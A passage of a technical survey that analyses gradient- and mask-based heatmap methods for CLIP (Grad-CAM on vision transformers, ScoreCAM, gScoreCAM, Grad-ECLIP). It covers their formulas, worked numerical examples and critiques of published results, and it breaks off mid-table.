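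For tensors with separate attention heads (F2 and F3), the program must also either add up the heads before applying the ReLU or apply the ReLU to each head and then add. Suppose two heads give one patch the values 3 and −2, and another patch 1 and 1. Adding first gives the patches totals of 1 and 2, while applying the ReLU first gives them 3 and 2, so the order changes which patch is hotter. GAE, an attention-based method that Chefer and colleagues published in 2021, removes negative values before combining the heads. In the notation of *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026), it multiplies the attention weights by the positive part of their gradients and then averages over the heads.

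Six tensors, 12 blocks and two kinds of channel weight give at least 144 combinations, a few of which produce blank maps. Wall and colleagues put the number of plausible maps for a single ViT-B/16 at well over 100. They computed a large set of them for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which their classifier had recognized correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, others covered its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last one. The choice of tensor, block and channel weight can therefore determine whether a map highlights the dog, but the example doesn't show which choice is best, since it used one image and a classifier trained on ImageNet rather than CLIP.

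Wall and colleagues point out that this freedom lets researchers pick, deliberately or not, the map that looks most convincing. The ambiguity also affects comparisons between methods, because a new method that beats "Grad-CAM" on a ViT has only beaten the version it was tested against. Chefer and colleagues used the class token's attention in the last layer as the feature map for their Grad-CAM baseline, which they said was the best way they had found to apply the method. Zhao and colleagues instead used the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer.

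### How papers report their recipes

To find out how often researchers specify what they did, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar in April 2026 for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept those from major computer vision conferences, the machine learning conference NeurIPS and the journal IEEE Access. Of about 550 candidates, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a ViT or a model based on one.

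Of these 175 papers, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM or similar methods for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted Grad-CAM to ViTs. Another 18 cited such work without saying they had used its method, 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library, and 13 cited nothing for the method.

Of the 26 papers, 13 described a distinct method of their own, and the other 13 each adopted one of those methods. Eight adopted the most popular method, which came from ALBEF, another vision-language model. It relies on ALBEF's cross-attention between words and image patches, so it cannot be applied to CLIP without changes. Only one paper adopted CLIP-ES, the method by Lin and colleagues.

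The audit measures what the papers report, not the quality of their maps. A paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM may have used a sensible target layer, but readers cannot tell which layer it used. For 135 of the 175 papers, the consequences are limited because they used the maps only as illustrations. Of the rest, 23 used them as part of a method, and 17 used them for quantitative analysis, where an unstated choice can affect the results.

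### Two recent recipes

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, the 2025 study that compares maps for several prompts, records features and gradients at the final MLP layer of CLIP's ViT-L/14. If this is the MLP in the last block, its patch gradients are all zero, so averaging them over the height and width of the grid, as the paper's formula does, would give a blank map.

The published maps are not blank. For the prompt "a green square" and an image of a red square and a green circle, the heat covered both shapes. The program must therefore have departed from that reading of the method, perhaps by including the class token in the average or by using an earlier layer. The paper interprets the heat on both shapes as a failure to bind color to shape. But if the class token supplied the weights, the map shows that both shapes' tokens resemble the change to the class token that would raise the score. It cannot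 show that the score relied on either shape's tokens.

Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, used a different formula to compare five medical image-text models in October 2026. They multiplied each patch feature by its own derivative, without averaging over patches:

$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k A_i^k \, \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_i^k}\Big)$$

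The sum is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if the patch's features shrank to zero. It preserves the differences between locations that Grad-CAM removes by averaging.

The features come from the fourth block from the end, and this choice is crucial for the formula. On CLIP, the second-last block's output would give zero for every patch, because each patch's gradient there is perpendicular to its features. At earlier blocks the product is generally not zero, because the next block adds its attention output to the unnormalized token. Doubling the token therefore changes the proportions of the sum and can change the score.

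Counting from the end also selects different depths in different models. Bappy and colleagues' model has 24 blocks, so they take its map from the 21st. Two of the models they compared it with use a ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, so the same rule selects the ninth. This may explain some of the differences between the models' maps. Bappy and colleagues presented the maps as selected examples and did not measure localization with them.

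Another figure in the same paper uses the gradient at the patch tokens of the final block. This can work only if those tokens contribute to the image embedding, so it would fail on CLIP, where they do not.

### Heat at unrelated points

Even with usable gradients, ViT maps often have bright spots away from the named object. Zhao and colleagues found that their Grad-CAM maps could highlight the object but were very noisy. They took this to suggest that the features of ViT layers are "unsuitable for CAM methods", and Grad-ECLIP uses the value vectors of the last attention layer instead.

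Zhao and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that the features are only part of the problem. MaskCLIP, the method from *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, also starts from the last attention layer's value vectors. It passes them through the later linear layers and compares the results with the text embedding. Zhao and colleagues report that MaskCLIP also highlights unrelated points, so switching from block outputs to value vectors is not enough to remove stray highlights. They also found Grad-CAM's background noisier than Grad-ECLIP's on CLIP's ResNet-50, which has no patch tokens, so the switch is not relevant to every case.

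This may be partly because a patch token's features describe more than its own square. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* reports that maps of a single neuron's activity were not tightly focused on the colored shapes in simple synthetic images. It suggests that many layers of attention may have moved information between tokens, and that the model may be using background tokens as storage. For the second possibility, it cites Darcet and colleagues, who found that vision transformers tend to use less important tokens, often in the background, to combine information from other tokens.

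If CLIP stores information about a dog in the token for a patch of wall, the matching score may depend on that token. A heatmap that highlights the wall would then accurately reflect the computation at that layer, but it would localize the dog poorly. It would also mislead anyone who took it to mean that the wall's pixels had raised the score.

Grad-CAM could also exaggerate such tokens. If their feature vectors are unusually long, maps from the second-last block's output will tend to give them extreme values, as with the wall patch in the numerical example. This follows from the formula and CLIP's architecture, but whether it explains the stray points in actual CLIP maps is still conjecture. One could test this by making maps from the same images before and after the last block's first normalization, which gives all tokens about the same length. If long vectors are responsible, many of the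 stray points should fade after normalization.

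## ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM: weighting channels by the score of masked images

Grad-CAM's channel weights measure how the matching score responds to tiny changes in the features. ScoreCAM measures the effect of a much larger change. It uses each channel as a mask to keep only the parts of the image where that channel is strong, runs the network on the masked image, and computes the channel's weight from the resulting score.

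Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced the method for ordinary image classifiers in *Score-CAM* (2020). They had noticed that Grad-CAM's weights could disagree with the scores of masked images. In one picture, they tested three channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021 by keeping only the region that each one highlighted. The channel with the highest weight, which covered the head, raised the class score the least. They suspected that this happened partly because Grad-CAM averages the gradients and partly because gradients can shrink to almost nothing on their way back through the network.

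### From mask to channel weight

For each channel $k$, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales it so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. It then multiplies the image by this mask, pixel by pixel, which preserves the areas where the channel is strong and fades out the rest. (The usual preprocessing subtracts an average color first, so the hidden areas turn a uniform grayish tone, not black.) With $I_0$ for a blank image, the contribution of channel $k$ is

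$$M_k = \mathrm{rescale}\big(\mathrm{enlarge}(A^k)\big), \qquad c_k = S(I \odot M_k,\, T) - S(I_0,\, T)$$

A softmax turns the contributions into channel weights, and the heatmap is again a weighted sum:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j)}, \qquad H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A_i^k\Big)$$

On CLIP's ResNets, the final ReLU has no effect because the softmax weights and the active features in the target layer are always positive.

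Chen and colleagues leave out the blank image when they apply the method to CLIP. This doesn't change the weights when they come from a softmax, because subtracting the same number from every score has no effect on a softmax's output. It would matter if the scores themselves served as weights. For example, if the blank image scored 0.12 and a masked image 0.18, subtracting the blank image's score would reduce the channel's weight from 0.18 to 0.06.

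The shape of a channel's mask is the only property of the channel that affects its weight. Two channels with the same pattern across the image get the same weight, even if one raises the matching score and the other lowers it. ScoreCAM therefore measures how well the highlighted part of the image matches the text, not how the network uses the channel.

ScoreCAM did better than Grad-CAM in a masking test on classifiers. Wang and colleagues used each method's heatmap to choose which half of the pixels to hide in 2,000 ImageNet pictures, then measured the percentage drop in class probability. The average drop was 31.5 percent with ScoreCAM and 47.8 percent with Grad-CAM. The test favors ScoreCAM somewhat, since its weights come from the same kind of masking.

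### gScoreCAM's five steps

Chen and colleagues found that ScoreCAM was the most accurate existing method for locating objects with CLIP's ResNets, but it needs one forward pass per channel and its maps were often noisy. They attribute the noise to channels that respond to many unrelated details, including written words. OpenAI describes one such unit in CLIP, a "finance neuron" that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$".

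gScoreCAM addresses both problems by using only the channels with the highest gradients:

1. Run the image and the text through CLIP once, and record the $N$ channels at the target layer.
2. Run one backward pass from the matching score to get the gradients of those channels.
3. Average each channel's gradient over all locations, keep the $k$ channels with the highest averages, and use them to make $k$ masked images.
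4. Run the masked images through CLIP to get $k$ matching scores.
5. Weight the $k$ channels by these scores and add them up, leaving out the other $N - k$.

In RN50x16, $N$ is 3,072, and Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 300, about a tenth of the channels. Their ablation study makes clear that the average is taken over the layer's height and width. At one point they instead describe it as an average over "three color channels", which cannot apply to a layer with 3,072 channels.

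That average is Grad-CAM's channel weight $\alpha_k$, so gScoreCAM uses Grad-CAM's weights to choose the channels, then discards them and computes new ones. Since a little over half of Grad-CAM's weights are positive on CLIP, the top 300 will normally all be channels that raise the score. The ranking doesn't depend on how active a channel is, so a channel that is zero throughout the image can take one of the 300 places and add nothing to the map.

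### An example with four channels

Take a 2 × 2 grid with a wall and a window in the top row and a dog and a sofa in the bottom row. The text is "dog". The table lists the channels' values in each cell, their average gradients and the matching scores of the masked images:

| | Dog | Sofa | Wall | Window | Average gradient | Score of masked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
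| Channel 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Channel 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Channel 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.28 |

With $k = 2$, gScoreCAM keeps channels 1 and 2. The first mask is 1 at the dog and 0 elsewhere, so the masked image contains only the dog. The second is 1 at the sofa and 0.25 at the dog, which leaves the sofa and a faint dog. If the scores are used as the weights, the heat is 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 1 = 1.35 at the dog, 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 at the sofa, and 0 at the wall and the window.

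ScoreCAM uses all four channels. Channel 4 gets a weight of 0.28, nearly the highest, although raising it would lower the matching score. Its mask happens to leave the dog visible, and that is all the masked score measures. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, the maps are:

| | Dog | Sofa | Wall | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| ScoreCAM | 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
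| gScoreCAM | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

In Grad-CAM's map, channel 4's negative weight cancels most of the dog's heat, so the sofa is the hottest region. ScoreCAM has no negative weights, so the dog is hottest, but every channel adds some heat and the wall and window light up faintly. gScoreCAM removes this background heat, but the sofa stays hot because channel 2 has a high gradient.

### The cost of masking

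On RN50x16, ScoreCAM needs 3,073 forward passes, one for the original image and one for each channel. Chen and colleagues measured an average of 55.75 seconds per image-text pair on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. gScoreCAM needs 301 forward passes and one backward pass, and took 7.40 seconds, which is about 7.5 times faster. Grad-CAM took 0.21 seconds on the same card, so gScoreCAM still takes about 35 times as long as Grad-CAM.

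These times are for a single text. ScoreCAM's masks depend only on the image, so a program could store the embeddings of the 3,072 masked images and compare them with any number of texts with almost no extra computation. gScoreCAM selects its channels by a gradient that changes with the text, so each new text can require up to 300 new masked images. Much of gScoreCAM's speed advantage may disappear when mapping ten or more texts on the same image.

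### How the scores become weights

Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether gScoreCAM applies a softmax to the scores before using them as channel weights. Their equation for ScoreCAM includes a softmax. Their algorithm for gScoreCAM uses the CLIP scores as the coefficients, but refers back to an equation that contains a softmax. Descriptions of ScoreCAM also differ between papers. For example, *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the class probability of each masked input as the weight, with no softmax across the channels.

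When Wang and colleagues used a classifier's plain class scores as channel weights for a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals. They chose the softmax because it made the map highlight only the cat. This works because a classifier's unnormalized scores can differ by several units, and the softmax magnifies such differences.

CLIP's cosines are much closer together. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses the matching score to rate captions, reports no negative cosine in any of the collections it examined. In a passage that *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes, it gives the usual range as roughly 0 to 0.4. Scores of 0.30 and 0.15, as in the example, are therefore realistic for a good match and a poor one. A softmax over such small numbers almost erases the difference:

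$$\frac{e^{0.30}}{e^{0.30}+e^{0.15}} \approx 0.54, \qquad \frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{15}} \approx 0.9999997$$

The second expression is the same calculation after CLIP's learned factor of 100. The factor made no difference to Grad-CAM's final map, but here it changes everything:

| Weights from | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Heat at the sofa (dog = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Softmax of cosines | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
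| Softmax of 100 × cosines | 0.9999997 | 0.0000003 | 0.00 |

Chen and colleagues built their implementation on the pytorch-grad-cam library, whose ScoreCAM code applies a softmax across the channels to the scores of all the masked images. The code that connects CLIP to the library determines whether these scores already include the factor of 100.

Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each channel overlaps with the named object, then averaged these overlaps using each method's channel weights. The average was 0.0380 with equal weights and 0.0881, or 2.3 times as high, with ScoreCAM's weights. A softmax over plain cosines could not produce that increase. If the cosines for one image's masked versions span at most 0.4, no channel can get more than $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times the average weight, and the weighted overlap can't exceed 0.057. Reaching 0.0881 would require a span of at least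 0.84.

Dividing each cosine by the sum of the cosines could give 0.0881 only if nearly all the overlap came from channels that scored more than twice the average. Chen and colleagues also list the methods whose weights they had to normalize for this experiment because the weights did not add up to one, and ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM are not on the list. Both points suggest that they used a softmax over scaled scores.

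If so, the heatmap comes mostly from the few channels whose masked images best match the text, more than from a blend of 300 channels. With a factor of 100, a channel whose masked image scores 0.03 below the best one gets a twentieth of the best one's weight, and a channel that scores 0.10 below gets less than a twenty-thousandth. Reimplementing the method with plain cosines would therefore produce noticeably different maps.

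A softmax over the wrong numbers can also make all the channel weights equal. In *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally*, a bug report on another library's ScoreCAM, amirro1 (2024) found that the softmax pushed every channel weight to 1 even though the scores differed. The code applied the softmax within each prediction instead of across the channels. The same would happen with CLIP if a program computed each masked image's probability over only one text, since that probability is always 1.

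### Selection and score weighting

gScoreCAM differs from Grad-CAM in which channels it uses and in how it weights them. Chen and colleagues' ablations help to separate the two. They drew a box around the hottest area of each map and counted how often it matched the labelled box well enough.

| Channels used | ImageNet-v2 (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 55.12 | 18.55 |
| Top 20 | 49.83 | 15.72 |
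| Top 100 | 54.97 | 19.25 |
| Top 200 | 53.75 | 20.50 |
| Top 300 | 56.61 | 20.83 |
| Top 400 | 56.60 | 20.89 |
| Top 500 | 57.38 | 20.89 |
| Top 600 | 56.55 | 20.89 |

Accuracy on COCO rises quickly up to about 200 channels and then levels off. Chen and colleagues chose 300 channels because this performed almost as well as 500 and took 60 percent of the time. They also used 300, without further tuning, for RN50x4, which has 2,560 channels, and gScoreCAM again matched or beat full ScoreCAM.

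In the first row, with 300 channels picked at random, the method reached 18.55 percent on COCO, while Grad-CAM reached 11.59 percent with all 3,072. Choosing the top 300 by gradient instead added only another 2.3 points. By this accounting, about three quarters of gScoreCAM's advantage over Grad-CAM on COCO comes from weighting the channels by their masked scores, and about a quarter comes from choosing them by gradient. On ImageNet-v2, the random 300 did better than the top 200.

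A scaled softmax would explain why random channels do so well. If the map depends mainly on the few best masks, the pool only has to include some good ones, and a random tenth of the channels usually will. With all 3,072 channels, ScoreCAM reached 20.43 percent on COCO, slightly less than with the top 300. Gradient selection therefore gives a pool about as good as the full set, with a tenth as many masks to score. Its main benefit is speed, though it may also remove a few misleading masks.

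The random baseline doesn't fully isolate the effect of the score weighting. Replacing Grad-CAM's weights with masked scores also removes all negative weights, and negative weights can erase the object. Their removal alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since Grad-CAM++ also avoids them and still did worse than Grad-CAM on COCO. A more direct test would keep the top 300 channels and give them either equal weights or their Grad-CAM weights. Chen and colleagues report no such test, and they give only one result for the random channels, without saying how much it varies between draws.

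The gScoreCAM paper compares three ways of ranking the channels, all with $k = 300$. Ranking by the average gradient gave 20.83 percent on COCO, ranking by the largest absolute gradient at any location gave 20.62 percent, and ranking by the average absolute gradient gave 20.35 percent. The last two can also select channels that strongly lower the score. The results hardly change, which is further evidence that the exact choice of channels matters less than the weighting.

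### Weight quality and noise

The overlap experiment also tests the channel weights more directly than the boxes do. For each channel, Chen and colleagues marked the cells above a threshold as the predicted object and computed the intersection over union with the true one. They repeated this for 20 thresholds from 0 to 0.95 and took the area under the resulting curve (AUC). The weighted average of these areas over all channels shows whether a method gives high weights to channels that cover the object. Total variation, the other measure in the table, adds up the differences between neighboring values in the finished heatmap:

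| | Mean weighted AUC | Mean total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.0380 | 1745 ± 268 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0390 | 885 ± 484 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0357 | 1500 ± 458 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.0881 | 1363 ± 391 |
| gScoreCAM | 0.0936 | 1301 ± 422 |

Grad-CAM's weights were barely better than equal weights, even though Chen and colleagues first discarded its negative weights, which they expected to improve its results. ScoreCAM's weights were more than twice as good. There was plenty of room for improvement, because a channel picked at random had an intersection over union of 0.145 with the object, while the best channel had 0.76.

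gScoreCAM can benefit from ranking channels by Grad-CAM's weights, even though those weights are only weakly related to overlap, because the ranking only has to leave enough good masks among the top 300. The masked scores can then be used to identify them. The improvement from 0.0881 to 0.0936 is also small, like the corresponding gain on COCO.

The experiment can underrate channels because it rates them one at a time, while a heatmap adds them together. One channel that covers a dog's head and another that covers its body may each have a low overlap with the dog, although their sum outlines it well. The experiment also measures localization but not faithfulness.

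Chen and colleagues interpret total variation as noise and conclude that gScoreCAM is less noisy than ScoreCAM. The difference of 62 is small compared with the spread of about 400 within each method, so the order may be reversed on many individual images. Low variation also isn't always good, since a completely blank map has a total variation of zero. Grad-CAM's low total variation is largely due to what its ReLU removes. Chen and colleagues caution that less noise does not guarantee better localization.

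### Vision transformers and other limits

On ViT-B/32, with $k$ still at 300, gScoreCAM keeps 39 percent of the 768 channels instead of a tenth. The smaller model makes it faster, at 0.84 seconds per map, but its accuracy on COCO falls from 20.83 percent with RN50x16 to 12.73 percent, about the same as GAE's 12.82 percent with ViT-B/32.

The true figure may be even lower. In the appendix to *gScoreCAM*, Chen and colleagues give 10.10 percent for what appears to be the same test, while GAE's figure is unchanged. They don't explain the discrepancy. Full ScoreCAM reached 10.21 percent in the same appendix, so selecting channels by gradient did not improve accuracy on the transformer.

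The results are probably weaker in part because a transformer's features can be negative, unlike those in the ResNet's target layer. If a channel is −5 at the dog and about 0 elsewhere, rescaling turns the −5 into 0 and the rest into about 1, so the mask hides the dog and leaves the background visible. Even with a high weight, that channel would lower the dog's heat in the final sum.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gScoreCAM does not generalize well to transformers. They also note that it is still much slower than methods that need a single forward pass, and that it adds a setting, $k$, that the user must choose. Masked images look unlike ordinary photographs, which is a problem for every method that scores them. A dog's head floating in a gray field may get an unusual score because the picture is strange, rather than because of what the head contributed to the original image's score.

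*DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addressed several of these issues. It also begins with the channels that have the highest gradients, but then applies singular value decomposition, which finds a small number of patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. Each pattern becomes one mask, so the network processes far fewer images than there are channels. DecomCAM starts from a blurred copy of the picture instead of a blank one and enhances the area under the mask, which keeps the result closer to a real photograph. The mask's weight is the difference between the scores of the enhanced and blurred images. For "dog wearing a shirt", some patterns highlighted the dog and others the shirt. Yang and colleagues report more accurate localization than earlier methods on CLIP.

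### The apple labelled "iPod"

Chen and colleagues also used gScoreCAM to reinterpret a well-known failure. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues investigated "typographic attacks", in which written words cause CLIP to misclassify an image. OpenAI reports that handwriting on a piece of paper is often enough. In the best-known example, CLIP gave a Granny Smith apple a probability of 85.6 percent for "Granny Smith" and 0.4 percent for "iPod". With a label reading "iPod" stuck on the apple, the probability fell to 0.1 percent for "Granny Smith" and rose to 99.7 percent for "iPod".

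gScoreCAM produced different maps of the labelled apple for "Granny Smith", "iPod" and the background. Chen and colleagues conclude that CLIP could tell these things apart all along. In their view, the error arose merely because the scene contains several objects and the task allows only one answer.

The maps do support part of this. They are evidence that CLIP's features still contain information about the apple, in a different place from the label. The probabilities are compatible with that too. CLIP multiplies cosines by 100, so odds of about 1,000 to 1 correspond to a difference in cosine of only 0.07, and the matching score for "Granny Smith" may still have been fairly high even though "iPod" scored higher.

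But the picture contains only an apple and a piece of paper, not an iPod, so the relevant evidence for the text "iPod" is the word on the paper. A map that highlights the label is right about where that evidence is, but it doesn't show that CLIP distinguishes the written name of a thing from the thing itself. OpenAI's findings suggest that it often doesn't. When "$$$" activated the finance neuron, for example, CLIP classified a dog as a piggy bank. A rule that allowed several answers per image would accept "Granny Smith", but it would probably still accept "iPod" too.

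The maps also cannot explain why "iPod" won, because they are rescaled and do not show which text scored higher. It would help to cover first the label and then the apple, and record the matching scores for both texts each time. If covering the label sharply lowered the score for "iPod" but barely changed the one for "Granny Smith", the word would have added a competing answer without suppressing the right one, much as Chen and colleagues suppose. If the score for "Granny Smith" rose sharply with the label covered, the word would also have interfered with CLIP's match for the apple.

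## Grad-ECLIP: separate weights for channels and locations

Grad-CAM applies the same channel weights at every location, so its maps hardly reflect how much attention each location received. ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM share this limitation, and they also run hundreds or thousands of masked images through the network. Grad-ECLIP adds a weight for each location and needs only one forward pass and a short backward pass. Zhao and colleagues derived it for vision transformers in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024). Their extended paper adds a fuller derivation, a version for ResNets and tests of the method's individual parts, mostly on ViT-B/16.

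### From the matching score to the heatmap

The derivation starts from the class token, the only token that CLIP turns into the image embedding. In the last block, the attention layer computes an output $o$ for the class token and adds it to the token's incoming state $x_{cls}$. Write $L$ for everything between that sum and the image embedding. If $L$ were linear, the embedding would split into two parts:

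$$F_I = L(o + x_{cls}) \approx L(o) + L(x_{cls})$$

The incoming state is the sum of the previous block's attention output and an earlier state. Repeating the split block by block turns the embedding into a sum with one term per attention layer, plus one for the initial class token. For a fixed text, the matching score splits into partial scores in the same way. For image maps, Zhao and colleagues keep only the last layer's term.

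That layer's output is the usual weighted sum of value vectors, with the class token's softmax weights $a_i$:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Next, Zhao and colleagues replace the score with a linear function of this output, $\sum_c w_c o_c$. They choose the weights that bring the function's gradient as close as possible to the score's gradient. Since the gradient of a linear function consists of its weights, the best choice is the score's own gradient:

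$$w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

These are the channel weights. Inserting the weighted sum for $o$ and exchanging the two sums, as in the original class activation map, gives each patch its own term:

$$\sum_c w_c o_c = \sum_c w_c \sum_i a_i v_{ic} = \sum_i a_i \sum_c w_c v_{ic}$$

Finally, Zhao and colleagues replace the attention weight $a_i$ with a spatial weight $\lambda_i$ and set negative results to zero:

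$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c \lambda_i v_{ic}\Big), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{s_i - \min_j s_j}{\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j}, \qquad s_i = q_{cls} \cdot k_i$$

The spatial weight is the similarity between the class token's query and the patch's key, rescaled so that the lowest value in the image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On ViT-B/16, Grad-ECLIP produces a 14 × 14 grid of heat values, which it enlarges to the size of the image.

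### The approximations

Between the matching score and the heatmap, the method makes six simplifications:

1. It treats the layers after the attention as linear.
2. It replaces the score with a linear function that has the same gradient.
3. It keeps only the last attention layer.
4. It leaves out the class token's own value vector.
5. It merges the attention heads into one.
6. It replaces the softmax weights with rescaled similarities.

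The layers after the attention include an MLP and layer normalization, both nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues' equations don't show the MLP separately, although the gradient passes through it. This omission may do little harm. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split the image embedding into each layer's direct contribution. They then replaced the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages over many images, which removes whatever the MLPs add directly about a particular image. The ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/16 fell only from 70.22 to 67.04 percent. They used OpenCLIP models trained on a public dataset, so the figures for OpenAI's models may differ.

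The linear function has the same gradient as the score but not the same value. The cosine's gradient is perpendicular to the image embedding, so if the embedding depended linearly on $o$ alone, the sum $\sum_c w_c o_c$ would be zero for every image and text. In the real network, earlier layers also contribute to the embedding, so the sum can be nonzero, but it still doesn't equal the score.

Unlike in the original class activation map, the heat values are therefore not shares of the matching score. The inner sum $\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$ is the rate at which the score rises as the class token takes in more of patch $i$'s value vector. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* shows that this sum equals the derivative of the score with respect to the attention weight $a_i$.

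Keeping only the last attention layer is harder to justify. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all attention layers except the last four with averages, accuracy barely changed. When they also replaced the contributions of the last four, accuracy fell drastically. A map of the last layer alone can therefore miss much of what the three layers before it add to the class token.

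The class token also attends to itself, so its own value vector contributes to $o$ as a patch's does, but the heatmap has no cell for this contribution. Merging the heads (12 in ViT-B/16) changes CLIP's matching scores, which is *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*'s main objection to the method.

### Why Grad-ECLIP drops the softmax

Zhao and colleagues replaced the softmax because it put nearly all the weight on a few patches. With softmax weights, their heatmaps looked the same as maps of the raw attention. The attention inside the image encoder doesn't depend on the text, so the maps for "dog" and "car" would be nearly identical, which is a serious defect in an explanation of the matching score.

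Other work confirms that attention in CLIP's vision transformers concentrates on a few tokens. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found about two or three tokens per image in ViT-L/14 that had unusually long feature vectors and received a large share of the other tokens' attention. When these tokens were masked, others took their place. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that such patches often lie in uniform or otherwise uninformative parts of the image. A patch can therefore get a high attention weight without showing anything relevant to the text.

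Merging the heads may make the concentration worse. Each head in ViT-B/16 has 64 channels and divides its dot products by $\sqrt{64}$. The merged head sums the dot products of all 12 heads and divides by $\sqrt{768}$, so its scaled dot product is $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times the average over the separate heads. Suppose every head's scaled dot product is 1 higher for one patch than for another. Each separate head then gives the first patch 2.7 times as much weight, and the merged head gives it about 32 times as much. The effect is weaker if different heads have higher dot products for different patches, because the differences partly cancel in the sum.

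An example with three patches shows what the replacement does. The value vectors have two channels, with channel weights of 1 and −0.5. The similarities are 2, 5 and 0, and for the softmax we assume that they already include the division by the square root of the key length. (This division makes no difference to the rescaled weights.)

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vector | (2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
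| Sum of channel weights × values | 2 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Similarity | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Softmax weight | 0.047 | 0.947 | 0.006 |
| Rescaled weight | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Heat with softmax weight | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Heat with rescaled weight | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Heat without spatial weight | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |

For instance, patch 1's heat with the rescaled weight is 0.4 × (1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0) = 0.80. With softmax weights, patch 2 is about eight times as hot as patch 1 because its weight is 20 times as large. With rescaled weights, patch 1 is slightly hotter than patch 2.

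The change of order shows a drawback of replacing the softmax weights. In this layer, the class token takes most of its information from patch 2, and whatever the softmax suppresses barely reaches it, however relevant to the text. Zhao and colleagues argue that important information may lie in several places, while softmax selects only the strongest. The suppressed information may have reached the class token in earlier layers, which the map leaves out. The looser weights might therefore partly make up for the missing layers, though nobody appears to have tested this.

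Softmax weights can also produce useful maps if the calculation keeps the heads separate and includes all the layers. Gandelsman and colleagues added up each patch's contributions over every head and layer, using the original attention weights, and compared the total with the text embedding. They used the resulting maps to outline objects and reported better results than earlier CLIP-based methods that needed no extra training. The sparse maps that Zhao and colleagues saw may therefore result as much from using a single layer and merging the heads as from the softmax.

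Zhao and colleagues also compared the full method with a version without the spatial weight, setting $\lambda_i = 1$ everywhere. This version's maps highlighted much the same objects but had more noise in the background and near the objects' edges. The full method also did better on most of their numerical tests.

### Properties of the rescaled weights

Rescaling can also make the weights more uneven than softmax does. If three patches have similarities of 5.0, 4.95 and 4.9, softmax gives them nearly equal weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, while rescaling gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. In every image, the patch with the lowest similarity gets a weight of zero, so it stays dark in the heat map even if its value vector strongly supports the match with the text.

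Conversely, one unusually low value can make the spatial weights almost irrelevant. If most similarities lie between 2 and 5 and one patch has −20, the other patches all get weights between 0.88 and 1. (The published code also scales the query and keys to length one before comparing them, a step that is missing from the formula and can change the patches' order.)

With rescaling, a patch that attracts attention regardless of its content still gets a high spatial weight, but its advantage is smaller than with softmax. If the similarity is 12 for such a patch, 5 for the dog and 0 for the lowest patch, softmax gives the first patch about 1,100 times the dog's weight, while rescaling gives it 2.4 times as much. Whether the patch lights up after rescaling depends mostly on its value vector. If $\sum_c w_c v_{ic}$ is negative, ReLU sets the patch to zero under either kind of weight.

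The spatial weights are the same for every text, because the queries and keys come from the image encoder alone, so all differences between the maps for "dog" and "frisbee" come from the channel weights. If the frisbee's patches have a spatial weight of 0.1, they get only a tenth of the heat they would get with a weight of 1, even when the text is "frisbee". The frisbee's patches can still be the hottest cells if the other patches don't support the text.

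This shared factor makes maps harder to compare. Using 60 images from COCO, Zhao and colleagues compared the map for a phrase, such as "young horse", with the sum of the maps for its two words. The average cosine similarity was 0.975 for adjective-noun phrases and 0.981 for verb-noun phrases. They concluded that CLIP breaks a phrase into concepts and adds them up. But some of this similarity comes from the method, because the three maps share their spatial weights and value vectors. Taking the higher of the two words' values in each cell, instead of adding them, gave similarities almost as high, at 0.962 and 0.974.

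### Differences from Grad-CAM and MaskCLIP

Grad-ECLIP differs from Grad-CAM on a vision transformer in three ways:

| | Grad-CAM | Grad-ECLIP |
|---|---|---|
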